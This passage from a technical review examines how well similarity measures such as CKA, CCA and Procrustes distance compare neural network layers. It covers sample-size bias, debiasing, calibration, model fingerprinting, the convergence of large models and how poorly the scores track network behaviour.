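| CCA, mean correlation | 1.4% | 85.3–94.9% |
| CCA, mean squared correlation | 10.6% | 87.8–95.3% |
| SVCCA, mean correlation | 9.9% | 75.9–89.5% |
| SVCCA, mean squared correlation | 15.1% | 84.7–90.8% |
| PWCCA | 11.1% | 87.0–96.1% |
| Linear regression | 45.4% | 36.9–83.7% |
| Linear CKA | 99.3% | 73.6–95.6% |
| RBF CKA, σ = 0.4 × median distance | 99.1% | 89.1–98.1% |

On the image networks, linear CKA was almost always right, while CCA and its variants did about as well as guessing or worse. SVCCA used the usual 99% threshold, but the other thresholds Kornblith and colleagues tried didn't reveal the layer structure either. On the Transformers, every measure did much better than guessing, and plain CCA beat linear CKA at three of the four recording points. One likely reason for the difference is that CCA tends to favour wide layers, which could not affect the Transformers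 because their layers all had the same width.

To pass the test, the corresponding layer only has to score higher than the other eight, so 0.7 against 0.6 counts as a success. A new network that no longer represented "person" at all could still pass, because the loss might lower all nine scores slightly and leave their order unchanged. However, Kornblith and colleagues found that the agreement reflects more than the separation of the ten categories. When they computed CKA within each category and averaged the results, the values were similar to those for all the images together.

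They also found that CKA between networks with different seeds approached 1 as the layers were widened, and that early layers got there with fewer channels than later ones. Untrained networks were much less similar to trained ones, so the similarity comes from training as well as architecture. Networks trained on CIFAR-10 and on CIFAR-100, a similar dataset with 100 categories, had similar early layers but different later ones. A high score in an early layer is therefore weak evidence about a readout that uses a late layer.

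### What two trainings have in common

To see what produces a CKA score, Kornblith and colleagues checked which directions two networks share. The vector uᵢ lists the positions of the n inputs along the ith principal direction of the first network. Multiplying uᵢ by that network's Gram matrix K only stretches it, in proportion to the variance along that direction. They also multiplied uᵢ by the second network's Gram matrix L. If the second network arranges the inputs in the same way, Luᵢ points along uᵢ and is about as long as Kuᵢ; otherwise, its direction or length differs.

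For two networks trained from different seeds, K and L had similar effects only on the directions with the most variance. In the 64-neuron layer before the output, the shared part had about ten dimensions, which matches the number of categories in CIFAR-10. This suggests that the networks share what they needed to fit the training labels and differ in most of the rest.

In the warehouse example, if "person" was a training category, a network trained from another seed would probably also have a high-variance direction for it. But if the network was trained to recognise shelves and pallets, and an engineer later found that a probe could also detect people, nothing in the training would push a second network to represent people in the same way. CKA between the two networks could be high even if the second network did not.

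### Learning a second task

Operators often continue training an existing network instead of starting again. This can cause catastrophic forgetting, a sharp loss of accuracy on an old task when a network learns a new one. In *Anatomy of Catastrophic Forgetting*, Ramasesh, Dyer and Raghu (2020) studied how a network's layers change in this setting. They trained networks of three standard designs (VGG, ResNet and DenseNet) on five CIFAR-10 categories and then on the other five, with a separate output layer for each task. They used CKA to compare each stage of the network before and after the second task, and found that the lower stages barely changed while the higher ones changed a great deal.

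Two interventions support the view that the higher layers cause the forgetting. Freezing the lowest layers during the second task hardly affected how well the network learned it, so learning the task required little change in those layers. After the second task, restoring the highest layers to their earlier weights recovered much of the accuracy on the first task, whereas restoring the lowest layers did not. Two common remedies, penalising changes to weights that were important for the old task and mixing old examples into the new training, reduced forgetting and also kept the higher layers more stable.

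Ramasesh and colleagues then tested whether the network had lost its information about the forgotten categories or whether the old output layer could just no longer use it. They trained a new linear classifier on the network's internal activations for images from the first task.

| Accuracy on the first task | DenseNet | ResNet | VGG |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the second task | 86.9% | 77.1% | 79.7% |
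| After the second task, old output layer | 47.5% | 59.2% | 58.8% |
| After the second task, new linear classifier | 80.2% | 75.9% | 79.0% |
| Untrained network, new linear classifier | 44.7% | 42.0% | 54.3% |

A new classifier with access to activations from the whole network recovered most of the lost accuracy, so the categories remained decodable even though frozen accuracy had collapsed. The new classifier relied less on the final layers than one trained before the forgetting did, so the information was not necessarily still in the layer the old readout used. The drop in CKA correctly located the layers that had changed, but it did not show whether the category information was gone or only needed a new readout.

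A layer's CKA also does not show which concepts the network has become worse at recognizing. In another experiment, Ramasesh and colleagues trained a network to sort images into six groups, three of animals and three of objects. They then continued training with different species in two of the animal groups, replacing foxes and porcupines with possums and raccoons, for example. Of the four groups whose images stayed the same, large carnivores lost the most accuracy. Retraining a warehouse network on new kinds of forklift might likewise harm its recognition of pallet trucks more than its recognition of people, but a single CKA score for the layer would not show whether it had.

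### Fine-tuned language models

Developers usually fine-tune language models in one of two ways. In supervised fine-tuning, the model learns to reproduce example answers. In reinforcement learning, it generates its own answers and receives a reward for good ones. In *RL's Razor*, Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal (2025) compared the two methods on a language model with 3 billion weights, selecting fine-tuned versions that had reached similar accuracy on the new task. They measured how similar each version was to the original on random Wikipedia paragraphs unrelated to the task, using a variant of CKA that counts only pairs of inputs that are near neighbours in both models. The similarity was 0.94 after reinforcement learning and 0.56 after supervised fine-tuning.

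The versions trained by reinforcement learning also kept more of their old abilities. Shenfeld and colleagues attribute this to the source of the training answers. A model that learns from its own answers mostly shifts probability among answers it was already likely to write, while outside examples can move it much further from its original behavior.

The similarity scores fit this account, but other evidence from the same work suggests that changes in activations predict forgetting poorly. In a small network trained on images of digits and clothing, the best predictor was the KL divergence on the new task, which measures how much the output probabilities had changed and accounted for 96% of the variation in forgetting. The distance between old and new activations accounted for only 52% to 55%. That distance increases even under a harmless rotation of the activations, so CKA might have done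 better.

A network could also score 0.94 despite a large change in a few places. *What Does an LLM Learn from Reinforcement Learning?* (2026) followed a language model through 13 checkpoints of reinforcement learning. It used a sparse autoencoder, an auxiliary network that rewrites activations as a long list of features, few of which are active at once. Substantial change was concentrated in about ten features, and the largest change in layer 27 was more than four times the largest in layer 6. The features that grew stronger mostly concerned formatting and the structure of an argument, while those that grew weaker had more to do with the content of the problem.

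Supervised fine-tuning also changes some concept directions more than others. *How LLM Task-Adaptation Reshapes Alignment* (2026) measures the directions for several concepts that bear on whether a model behaves as its developers intend. Fine-tuning moved some of these directions but left those for "stereotype" and "coordination" comparatively stable. So a low overall score, such as 0.56, does not imply that every concept's direction has moved.

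### Identifying a model's ancestor

A company that suspects a rival of fine-tuning its model without permission can use similarity measures to compare the two models' activations. *REEF* (2024) runs both models on 200 questions from TruthfulQA, a test built around common misconceptions, and computes CKA between their layers. CKA between corresponding layers of a model and its descendants averaged 0.993, while unrelated models scored low.

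In later tests, the method was better at ranking candidates than at deciding whether a single pair was related. *Beyond QA Matching* (2026) applied it to 34 language models, and it ranked the true source first in 15 of 22 cases and in the top three in 21. *From Representations to Computational Trajectories* (Tang, Wu and colleagues, 2026) compared 14 source models with 56 candidates from seven model families. The average CKA was 0.889 for related pairs and 0.728 for unrelated pairs. At the usual cutoff of 0.5, the method correctly identified all 98 related pairs but also classified all 672 unrelated pairs as related.

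Part of the problem is that CKA overstates similarity when there are few inputs, but correcting for this does not fully solve the problem. Tang and colleagues found corrected scores of 0.61 to 0.80 between seven unrelated models. When they replaced the trained weights with random ones, the average fell from 0.69 to 0.46, so training had made the models more alike. One small model was slightly closer to an unrelated model (0.685) than to its own fine-tuned version (0.674).

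Shared training data may be one cause of this convergence. *TokenPrint* (2026) describes a different fingerprint, which compares the words that a model's late layers favour in response to 250 fixed prompts. By this measure, models trained independently on identical data were at least as similar as models fine-tuned from the same base. Their average overlap was 0.48, compared with 0.39 for the fine-tuned models and 0.22 for models with no known connection. After a correction for differences in vocabulary, the first two figures were nearly equal, at 0.35 and 0.33.

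In image models too, a similarity measure can identify a network's general type but not its parent. In *The Cross-Architecture Substrate* (2026), a calibrated form of CKA identified the type of image network with an AUC of 0.92. But it identified the parent of only four of eight derived networks, and some descendants of one design looked more like a sibling design.

Results also depend on the measure and on the models in the comparison. *AttnDiff* (2026) reports that CKA, applied to fingerprints taken from models' attention patterns, averaged 0.99 for related models and 0.16 for unrelated ones, a wider gap than CCA or SVCCA gave. Tang and colleagues tested the same fingerprint on their own set of models and got an average of 0.75 for the unrelated pairs. *Towards Measuring Representational Similarity of Large Language Models* (Klabunde, Ben Amor and colleagues, 2023) applied four measures,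 all unaffected by rotation and uniform scaling, to 11 language models of about 7 billion weights each. On a set of common-sense questions, the measures' rankings of the model pairs had an average correlation of only 0.35. Falcon was an outlier under Procrustes distance and nearest neighbours, while the other two measures gave different outliers.

The warehouse operator knows that the new network came from the old one and wants the score to show how much the retraining changed, but results on known descendants suggest that it may not. Tang and colleagues compared Meta's language model Llama 2 with Code Llama, which Meta made by training Llama 2 on a further 500 billion tokens (words or pieces of words), mostly computer code. On the 200 TruthfulQA questions, the two had a CKA of 0.995. With the same method, *Beyond QA Matching* gives a score of only 0.816 for Alibaba's Qwen2.5-7B and the version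 that Alibaba fine-tuned to follow instructions.

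## How samples, outliers and the choice of inputs distort the scores

The comparison of Llama 2 with Code Llama used only 200 questions, although their layers have thousands of neurons. With so few inputs, CKA can come close to 1 even for two tables of unrelated random numbers. Similarity among the inputs can also raise a score. A single unusual input can lower it to almost 0.

### Why unrelated layers can score close to 1

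Tang and colleagues filled two tables with independent random numbers to simulate two unrelated layers of 8,192 neurons, each responding to 200 inputs. The standard formula for linear CKA gave the two tables a similarity score of 0.976.

The high score comes from the diagonals of the two Gram matrices. A diagonal entry is the dot product of one input's activations with themselves. If a layer has d neurons with independent activations of variance 1, this entry is a sum of d squares, which is about d. An off-diagonal entry is a sum of d products with random signs, which mostly cancel, leaving a typical size of about √d. With 8,192 neurons, the diagonal entries are about 8,192 and the others are typically about 90. Both matrices are then close to the same multiple of the identity matrix, so the cosine between them is close to 1.

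For n inputs, the diagonals contribute about nd² to the numerator of CKA, and the off-diagonal products cancel on average. In the denominator nothing cancels, because every entry is squared, and the off-diagonal entries add about n²d. Therefore

CKA ≈ nd² / (nd² + n²d) = d / (d + n)

which is 0.976 for Tang and colleagues' random tables. In *Correcting Biased Centered Kernel Alignment Measures in Biological and Artificial Neural Networks*, Murphy, Zylberberg and Fyshe (2024) give a version for layers of different widths. Two unrelated random layers of 512 neurons would score about 0.56 on 400 photographs and 0.05 on 10,000.

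Real neurons are not independent of one another, so the number of neurons usually overstates the problem. Shi, Han and colleagues (2026), in *From Plato to Aristotle*, give the exact average of CKA over all random pairings of one layer's rows with the other's:

chance level = √(PR₁ · PR₂) / (n − 1)

where PR₁ and PR₂ are the participation ratios of the two layers. If both are 10, the chance level on 400 photographs is only 0.025, however many neurons the layers have. This helps to explain why the bias was modest when Tang and colleagues compared 14 real language models on 200 questions. Removing it lowered the average score of unrelated pairs from 0.718 to 0.646, and that of related pairs from 0.843 to 0.801.

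The bias can still be serious in real data. Murphy and colleagues compared two image networks with brain recordings from people who had viewed the same pictures. When they shuffled the recordings so that these no longer matched the pictures, standard CKA fell only slightly for fMRI recordings and stayed the same for MEG recordings. Nearly all of the original score therefore did not depend on which picture a person was viewing.

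### The debiased estimator

The remedy is to leave out the comparisons of each input with itself. Let K̃ and L̃ be the two Gram matrices with their diagonals set to zero. Let kᵢ and lᵢ be the sums of their ith rows, and let k and l be the sums of all their entries. The numerator of CKA then becomes

H(K, L) = [Σᵢⱼ K̃ᵢⱼL̃ᵢⱼ + kl / ((n − 1)(n − 2)) − (2 / (n − 2)) Σᵢ kᵢlᵢ] / (n(n − 3))

The first term compares the two matrices over pairs of different inputs. The other two replace explicit centring, which would put values back on the diagonal. Debiased CKA is H(K, L) / √(H(K, K) · H(L, L)).

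This formula gives 0.001 instead of 0.976 for Tang and colleagues' random tables. Shi and colleagues show that debiased CKA averages exactly 0 over all random pairings, with a typical deviation of √(2 / (n(n − 3))), or about 0.007 for 200 inputs, so individual scores can be slightly negative.

Some bias remains, because a ratio of unbiased estimates is not itself unbiased. Xiong, Zavatone-Veth and colleagues (2026), in *Centered Kernel Distance*, prove that no unbiased estimator exists for CKA or for squared Procrustes distance. They study a measure without the division: the distance between the two centred Gram matrices after dividing each by its number of neurons. Its square does have an unbiased estimator, whose variance is at most a constant times

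D²ε + ε²

where D is the true distance and ε is 1/n plus one over the number of neurons sampled from each network. The complexity of the inputs does not affect this rate, so photographs do not require vastly more samples than simpler inputs do. The drawback is that, like an unscaled Procrustes distance, it depends on how large the activations are.

Debiased CKA can also be much too low if an analyst records only some of a layer's neurons. Its denominator compares each network with itself, and pairing a neuron with itself inflates that comparison. *Estimating Neural Representation Alignment from Sparsely Sampled Inputs and Features* (2025) finds that the score can then be arbitrarily small for perfectly aligned representations, and supplies a further correction. The error matters most for brain recordings, which capture a small fraction of the neurons in a region. The warehouse operator can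 avoid it by saving the whole layer's activations.

### Similarity already present in the inputs

Almost any network, even one with random weights, gives similar activations to two photographs with nearly identical pixels. The Gram matrices of two networks can therefore match simply because both resemble the Gram matrix of the raw pixels.

In *Deconfounded Representation Similarity for Comparison of Neural Networks*, Cui, Kumar and colleagues (2022) showed this with ResNet-18, a common image network. They made two effectively random networks by adding heavy noise to all its weights. The first-layer CKA between the two random networks was 0.99, compared with 0.95 between the original network and a version fine-tuned on CIFAR-10.

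Their correction removes the part of each Gram matrix that the raw inputs can predict:

1. Compute a Gram matrix K₀ from the raw inputs.
2. Find the multiple of K₀ that comes closest to K. By least squares, the multiplier is α = Σᵢⱼ K₀ᵢⱼKᵢⱼ / Σᵢⱼ K₀ᵢⱼ².
3. Subtract αK₀ from K, and do the same for L with its own multiplier.
4. Remove any negative eigenvalues from the results, since a true Gram matrix has none, and rescale what remains.
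5. Compute CKA from the two corrected matrices.

The correction lowered the random pair's score to 0.43 and the fine-tuned pair's to 0.72, which puts them in the expected order. This demonstration used only 20 images, so small-sample bias may have contributed to the original scores.

A larger test compared 50 pairs of random networks with 50 pairs of trained ones. The correction raised the share of trained pairs that scored clearly above the random ones from 24% to 50%, averaged over the network's blocks of layers. Neither version of CKA separated trained pairs from random ones in the later blocks.

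The correction made the most difference when the comparisons used different test data. Cui and colleagues fine-tuned a multilingual language model separately on English, Spanish, Polish and Russian, and compared each version with the original on sentences in its own language. The original model's training data contained more English than any other language, so they expected English fine-tuning to change the model least and Russian to change it most. Standard CKA tended to give the opposite order. Its scores had a rank correlation of −0.23 with the similarity of each language's data to English, and the correction raised this to 0.72.

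They expect the correction to matter much less when every comparison uses the same dataset, as would happen if the operator tested each update on the same photographs. A high score could still come mainly from lighting and shelving, which both networks pick up from the pixels. But subtracting pixel similarity could also remove some real agreement in how the networks represent people, because a person changes the pixels too. The method also assumes that input similarity contributes to each Gram matrix in a fixed proportion, which may not hold in deeper layers.

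Inherited similarity may also explain a result in *Reliability of CKA as a Similarity Measure in Deep Learning*, where Davari, Horoi and colleagues (2022) compared a network that had learned to classify CIFAR-10 images, one that had memorised random labels for them, and one that was untrained. CKA between their early layers was high, although their filters looked very different and linear probes showed that their features were not equally useful.

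### How moving a few points can lower a score

CKA can also be very low for two layers that differ in only one simple way. Davari and colleagues proved that this can happen when some of the points in a layer all move the same distance in the same direction.

Suppose a fraction ρ of the inputs keep their activations, and the activations of all the others move a distance c. As c grows without limit, linear CKA between the original layer and the altered one approaches

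(ρ / (1 − ρ)) · (‖m‖² / V) · √PR

Here m is the average activation vector of the points that stay in place, measured from the centre of the original layer. V is the average squared distance of all the original points from that centre, and PR is the original layer's participation ratio.

When c is large, the gap between the two groups dominates the altered Gram matrix, so the matrix contains little information beyond which group each input belongs to. CKA is then low unless the same division already accounted for much of the original geometry.

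The four-image example is a mild case. Tripling the second neuron's response moved the two images with people away from the two without, and lowered CKA to 0.62. For these images, ρ is 1/2, ‖m‖² is 1, V is 5 and PR is about 1.47. If the gap kept growing, CKA would approach 0.24, even though the old readout would still classify all four images correctly, with a growing margin.

For a single outlier, ρ = 1/n, so the first factor is 1/(n − 1). Here one point stays and all the others move, but after centring this is the same as moving the one point in the opposite direction. Suppose the operator has 1,000 photographs, the layer has a participation ratio of 10, and the outlier started at a typical distance from the centre, so that ‖m‖²/V = 1. The limit is then √10 / 999, or about 0.003, even though the activations for the other 999 photographs have not changed.

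The outlier has to move a long way to have this effect. If it moves by 18 times the typical distance from the centre, in a direction along which the other photographs hardly vary, CKA is about 0.71 and the Procrustes cosine is about 0.87. A nearest-neighbour score barely changes, because few photographs had the outlier among their neighbours. If the outlier also moves at right angles to the readout's weights, the readout's answer doesn't change for any photograph, including the outlier.

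Davari and colleagues tested the theorem on the last hidden layer of a CIFAR-10 network, using 10,000 images. They moved the representations of all the images in one category further away without crossing the boundaries between categories. CKA quickly fell towards 0, although the same linear classifier was more than 90% accurate on both versions of the layer.

Outliers can also raise a score if both layers contain them. Davari and colleagues cite earlier work that traced high CKA between the later layers of very large networks to a few dominant images. A simple check is to recompute the score without the inputs furthest from the centre. Davari and colleagues also recommend using several measures and plotting the activations.

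### Changing CKA on purpose

Davari and colleagues then tried to change a network's CKA scores without changing its outputs. They computed CKA between every pair of layers in a CIFAR-10 network that was 85.9% accurate. They then continued training the network to reproduce its original outputs while bringing the table of CKA scores closer to a chosen target.

| Target | Accuracy, linear CKA | Accuracy, RBF CKA |
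|---|---|---|
| Original network | 85.9% | 85.9% |
| Make the first and last layers similar | 85.4% | 85.5% |
| Make all layers similar | 85.5% | 85.4% |
| Make all layers dissimilar | 85.4% | 84.3% |

The researchers could even alter networks so that the table of scores resembled a picture of a Christmas tree or a carrot, while keeping the networks' accuracy at 85.3% or higher. In one of these networks, they found that training had moved the representations of some images of a single category far from the rest. The theorem describes this same method, but the researchers had not specified it in the training.

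These experiments changed the similarity between layers of one network. The evidence that behaviour stayed the same comes mostly from overall accuracy, which could hide changes on particular images. Davari and colleagues add that manipulations like these may not occur in many ordinary applications, but they advise more caution when the training procedure is unknown, as with a model downloaded from the internet. An operator who retrains the network in-house faces less risk of deliberate manipulation than one who buys an update from a supplier that advertises its CKA score.

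### Calibrating a score against shuffled data

Debiasing formulas apply to particular measures. A more general approach is to find the score that any given measure would produce for two unrelated layers. *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (Gröger, Wen and Brbić, 2026) does this by shuffling the rows of one table, which pairs each input's activations in one network with a random input's activations in the other. Shuffling preserves the geometry within each layer but destroys the correspondence between them.

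They repeat the shuffle, for example 200 times, and set a threshold τ that only about 5% of the shuffled scores exceed. For a measure with a maximum of 1, the calibrated score is

(s − τ) / (1 − τ)

where s is the original score, or 0 if s is below τ. If the original score is 0.80 and the threshold is 0.60, the calibrated score is 0.50.

Searching for the best-matching layers also inflates the score. Two models with 32 layers each have 1,024 pairs of layers, and the highest of 1,024 scores will be high partly by luck. To correct for this, Gröger and colleagues apply the same shuffle to every layer of one model, repeat the whole search and record the highest score. They use the highest scores from repeated shuffles to set the threshold. Calibrating each pair separately and then choosing the highest result would still leave some inflation.

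The method assumes the inputs are interchangeable. Successive frames from one warehouse camera are not, so the operator would need to shuffle them in a way that keeps related frames together.

### Do large models converge?

The Platonic representation hypothesis, which Huh and colleagues proposed in 2024, holds that as networks become more capable, they come to represent the world in the same way, even if they learn from different data or media, such as images and text. Part of the evidence was that similarity scores between vision and language models rose with the language models' ability.

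Larger models usually have more layers and wider ones, and either can raise a score by chance. Gröger and colleagues therefore repeated the comparison with calibrated scores, using 1,024 captioned images and 204 pairs of models. For each pair, they took the highest score over all layers. The table gives the correlation between that score and the language model's ability.

| Measure | Before calibration | After calibration |
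|---|---|---|
| Linear CKA | 0.86 | 0.45 |
| Procrustes distance | 0.89 | 0.39 |
| Shared nearest neighbours | about 0.85 | about 0.85 |

They concluded that width and depth accounted for most of the apparent convergence in overall geometry. The remaining convergence was growing agreement about which inputs are close neighbours, but not about how far apart those neighbours are. They call this narrower claim the Aristotelian representation hypothesis. *What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?* (2026) cautions that the contrast is hard to interpret because the two groups of measures differ in what they compare as well as in scale.

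Shi and colleagues argue that the calibration itself may have removed the trend. The chance level of CKA is higher for layers with a higher participation ratio. When the calibration uses the maximum over all layers, its threshold depends on the pair of layers with the highest chance level, even if a different pair produced the actual maximum. If that threshold rises faster with model size than the score does, calibration can cancel or reverse a trend.

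They tested this on four families of language models, using the rank correlation between a model's size and its highest CKA with vision models:

| Family | Before calibration | After calibration |
|---|---|---|
| BLOOMZ | 0.89 | −0.02 |
| LLaMA-1 | 0.68 | −0.85 |
| OpenLLaMA | 0.88 | 0.18 |
| Pythia | 0.93 | 0.89 |

The trend persisted in Pythia, the only family where the original score rose faster than the threshold. With debiased CKA, calibration changed the trends by at most 0.06 in any family. When Shi and colleagues compared fixed layers instead of searching for the best pair, the calibrated CKA trends kept their direction in all four families. LLaMA-1 and OpenLLaMA had only three sizes each, too few to establish a trend. Shi and colleagues conclude that convergence in overall geometry remains an open question.

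The results also depended on how the activations were prepared. At the middle layers of the BLOOMZ models, the CKA trend was 0.70 with the preparation that Huh and colleagues used, which limits extreme activations and then scales each input's activation vector to length 1. With the scaling alone, it was −1.00.

Nearest-neighbour scores depend on the number of inputs too. With ten neighbours per input, Shi and colleagues found that the median overlap between vision and language models fell from 0.091 on 256 images to 0.0085 on 16,384. In a larger collection, the ten nearest images are much closer together, so the test is stricter. The chance level, k/(n − 1) for k neighbours, falls even faster, so the overlap rose relative to chance, from about 2 times to about 14 times. Scores were far more stable when the number of neighbours grew in proportion to the number of images.

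### The baseline from another training run

A network and its retrained version will almost always score higher than shuffled data, so that baseline does not help the operator much. A more useful baseline is the score between two networks that differ only in their random seed, because it shows how much a layer changes from a change of seed alone.

The operator can't reuse that baseline from another project, because it depends on the training data. Umar and Laio (2026), in *Signal-to-Noise Ratio and Sample Size Govern Representational Alignment in Neural Networks*, trained pairs of identical networks on separate samples of data from the same source. They measured how well an input's nearest neighbour in one network predicted its close neighbours in the other. Networks trained on less noisy data were more alike, but more data did not always increase their similarity. Similarity was lowest near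 the interpolation threshold, where a network can only just fit all its training examples exactly.

For a simple linear network they derived a formula. Let r be the number of training examples divided by the number of input dimensions, and let SNR be the ratio of signal to noise in the data. If r is greater than 1, the correlation between the directions that the two networks learn is

SNR / (SNR + 1 / (r − 1))

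With an SNR of 5, the correlation is 0.98 at r = 10 and 0.83 at r = 2, but only 0.33 at r = 1.1. It falls to 0 at r = 1, the interpolation threshold, and is above 0 again for smaller r. Umar and Laio found the same general pattern in image networks trained on CIFAR-10, with random errors in the training labels in place of noise. So if the warehouse's new photographs have less reliable labels than the old ones, the similarity score may fall for reasons not specific to people.

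### What to report with a score

Suppose the operator reports a CKA of 0.93 between the old and new networks. A reader needs five further pieces of information to interpret it:

- Inputs: where the photographs came from, how many contain people, and whether many are frames from the same video. If only 20 of 2,000 photographs contain people, the networks could treat those 20 very differently with little effect on the score.
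- Sample size: the number of photographs, preferably with a range that shows how much the score varies when the operator resamples them.
- Estimator: whether the score is standard or debiased, how the operator prepared the activations, and whether the layer was fixed in advance or chosen because it scored highest.
- Null baseline: the score after shuffling, with the same estimator and the same search over layers.
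- Seed-to-seed baseline: the scores of several networks trained on the old data with different seeds. If the new network started from the old weights, the fair comparison is with networks that also started from those weights and continued training on the old data.

If the seed-to-seed scores range from 0.90 to 0.94, a score of 0.93 is no evidence that the new photographs changed the layer more than a new seed would have. If the seed-to-seed scores range from 0.98 to 0.99, the same 0.93 suggests that the photographs did.

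## Whether similarity scores track what networks do

A baseline can show that a score is unusually low for a retrained network, but not whether the difference affects the network's behaviour. Researchers have therefore compared similarity scores with measures of behaviour, such as how accurately a probe decodes information from a layer or how often two networks give the same answer. The results vary with the similarity measure, the networks and the behaviour.

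### Sensitivity and specificity

Ding and colleagues borrow two criteria from statistical testing. A measure is sensitive if it responds to changes that affect what a network can do, and specific if it is unaffected by other changes. Either is easy to achieve alone. For example, a measure that gave every pair of layers a perfect score would be completely specific, but useless because it would never detect a change.

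Ding and colleagues tested specificity on BERT, a language model with 12 layers of 768 neurons. BERT models trained from different seeds make much the same predictions on ordinary text, so their corresponding layers should be close. The team compared each layer of one model with that model's other layers and with every layer of a second model trained from another seed, averaging over five pairs of models. By PWCCA, layer 7 of the first model was further from layer 7 of the second than from any other layer of its own network. CKA did better: by that measure, the first model's layer 7 was closer to the second's layer 7 than to layers 4 and 10 of its own network. Procrustes distance made the same distinction only for layers four or five steps apart.

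To test the measures' sensitivity, Ding and colleagues deleted principal components from BERT's last layer, starting with those that had the least variance. They trained a linear probe on what remained to classify film reviews as positive or negative. The probe was 80% accurate on the full layer, compared with 50% for guessing. For each measure, they recorded how much they could delete before the reduced layer was further from the original than a layer trained from a different seed was.

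| Measure | Components deleted before the distance exceeds seed-to-seed variation | Probe accuracy at that point |
|---|---|---|
| PWCCA | about 55% | 75% |
| Procrustes distance | about 85% | 70% |
| CKA | 97% | 63% |

CKA did not detect the damage until the probe had lost more than half of its advantage over guessing. PWCCA detected it earliest, even though it had done worst on the seed test.

The formulas for CKA and Procrustes distance explain the difference between them. The components that remain match the original perfectly, so only their share of the variance matters. If λᵢ is the variance of the ith component, then

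CKA = √(sum of λᵢ² over the components kept / sum of λᵢ² over all components)

Procrustes cosine = √(sum of λᵢ over the components kept / sum of λᵢ over all components)

Suppose that 23 of the 768 components share 90% of the variance equally, and the other 745 share the remaining 10%. Deleting those 745 lowers the Procrustes cosine to 0.95, but CKA only to 0.9998. If the warehouse network spread its information about people over many weak directions, as BERT seems to do with sentiment, CKA could stay near 1 despite a serious loss of that information.

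### Predicting differences in accuracy

Corresponding layers from different seeds are not always equally good, so a measure that separates them may be picking up a real difference. Ding and colleagues therefore replaced the two intuitive tests with a procedure that ties every comparison to a measured ability:

1. Collect many representations that differ in some respect, such as seed or depth.
2. Take the one with the highest accuracy on a chosen task as the reference.
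3. For each of the others, record its distance from the reference and the difference in accuracy.
4. Compute the rank correlation between the distances and the accuracy differences.

A correlation of 1 would mean that the measure ranks the representations exactly by how far their accuracy differs from the reference's. The table gives the main results. PWCCA has no score for the image networks because their layers had more neurons than there were inputs.

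| What varied | Accuracy measured | Procrustes | CKA | PWCCA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Seed and layer (BERT) | Probe for film-review sentiment | 0.89 | 0.91 | 0.83 |
| Seed and deleted components (BERT) | Probe for film-review sentiment | 0.86 | 0.75 | 0.87 |
| Fine-tuning seed (BERT) | Misleading sentence pairs | 0.55 | 0.46 | 0.57 |
| Pretraining and fine-tuning seeds (BERT) | Stress test with antonyms | 0.24 | 0.23 | 0.20 |
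| Pretraining and fine-tuning seeds (BERT) | Stress test with numbers | 0.07 | 0.12 | 0.03 |
| Seed (image networks) | Corrupted CIFAR-10 photographs | 0.06 | 0.06 | – |

The first two rows involve large changes, and all three measures did well. The third row is a harder test, covering 100 models that started from the same pretrained BERT and learned the same task, judging whether one sentence follows from another. The models did about equally well on ordinary sentences. On pairs that share their words but differ in meaning, such as "the judge thanked the lawyer" and "the lawyer thanked the judge", their accuracy ranged from 0 to nearly 60%. Ding and colleagues computed the similarity scores only from ordinary sentences, but the scores still partly predicted these differences. The result depended on the layer. In the last layer, the correlation was 0.57 for PWCCA but only 0.19 for CKA.

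Every measure failed in the last three rows. On the stress test with numbers, the correlation at most layers was not statistically distinguishable from zero. For photographs with altered contrast, the Procrustes correlation was −0.23, so networks closer to the reference tended to differ from it more in accuracy. Ding and colleagues suggest that accuracy may have varied too little in these tests, or that accounting for two sources of variation at once is hard. The last row is much like the case of an operator who retrains the warehouse network from a new seed and wants to know how it will perform in poor lighting.

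### A benchmark without a winner

Two networks can have the same accuracy but make mistakes on different inputs, so differences in accuracy are a crude standard for judging similarity measures. *ReSi* (Klabunde, Wald and colleagues, 2025) uses a wider set of standards, applying six tests to 24 measures across 14 network designs and seven datasets of images, text and graphs (collections of linked items).

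Two of the tests compare similarity scores with the predictions of ten networks that differ only in their seed. Three others use groups of networks, each trained in a different way, and a good measure should give higher scores within a group than between groups. The last test compares layers of the same network. The table shows results for BERT on film reviews and for ResNet-18 on photographs from 100 ImageNet categories, with the text result first in each cell. The first, second and last rows are rank correlations. The others are areas under a precision-recall curve, where 1 means perfect separation of the groups.

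| What the measure should detect | CKA | Procrustes | Nearest neighbours (Jaccard) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Differences in accuracy | −0.06 / 0.36 | −0.14 / 0.21 | 0.17 / −0.11 |
| Differences in predicted probabilities | 0.48 / 0.30 | 0.40 / 0.24 | 0.54 / 0.36 |
| Training on partly or wholly random labels | 0.59 / 1.00 | 0.49 / 0.72 | 0.35 / 1.00 |
| Training with a cue that gives away the label | 0.38 / 1.00 | 0.43 / 1.00 | 0.64 / 1.00 |
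| Training on altered copies of the data | 0.61 / 0.90 | 0.52 / 0.71 | 0.39 / 0.79 |
| Distance between two layers | 0.96 / 0.87 | 0.99 / 0.55 | 0.96 / 0.55 |

No measure was best overall. Across all the tests, CKA ranked first for text, eighth for images and eleventh for graphs. The Jaccard measure ranked first for images, and Procrustes distance stayed in the top half for all three kinds of data. Klabunde and colleagues conclude that researchers should choose a measure for the task at hand, and that some tasks may need a new one.

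The test in the fourth row is the closest to the warehouse case, where the old network might recognise people by their shape and the new one by their reflective vests. The benchmark creates a similar difference by adding an artificial cue to the training data. The cue always matches the correct label for one group of networks, matches it some of the time for others and is random for the last. All three measures in the table separated the groups perfectly on the photographs, but on the film reviews CKA scored 0.38 and the best of the 24 measures scored only 0.64. An operator would therefore need to check that a measure detects such switches in similar networks before assuming that a high score rules out a switch to vests.

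Except for the comparison between layers, the tests use only the last hidden layer. Klabunde and colleagues also acknowledge that they can't fully control what a network learns, so two networks in the same group may have solved the task differently. The tests would then give a lower score to a measure that correctly separates them.

### Agreement with behaviour across many models

In *Evaluating Representational Similarity Measures from the Lens of Functional Correspondence*, Bo, Soni and colleagues (2024) looked at behaviour in finer detail. They compared 19 image models, including convolutional networks, Transformers and some untrained versions, on 20 datasets. Some datasets kept the ImageNet categories but changed the pictures, for example to silhouettes. Others were for new tasks, such as identifying flowers.

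For each model and dataset, the researchers trained a linear readout on the model's activations and recorded its answers on new images. They compared the models' answers in several ways, such as whether two models misclassified the same images or confused the same categories. Finally, they correlated behavioural similarity with representational similarity across all pairs of models.

| Measure | Average correlation with behavioural similarity |
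|---|---|
| Procrustes distance | 0.70 |
| Linear CKA | 0.66 |
| RSA | 0.53 |
| Linear regression | 0.30 |
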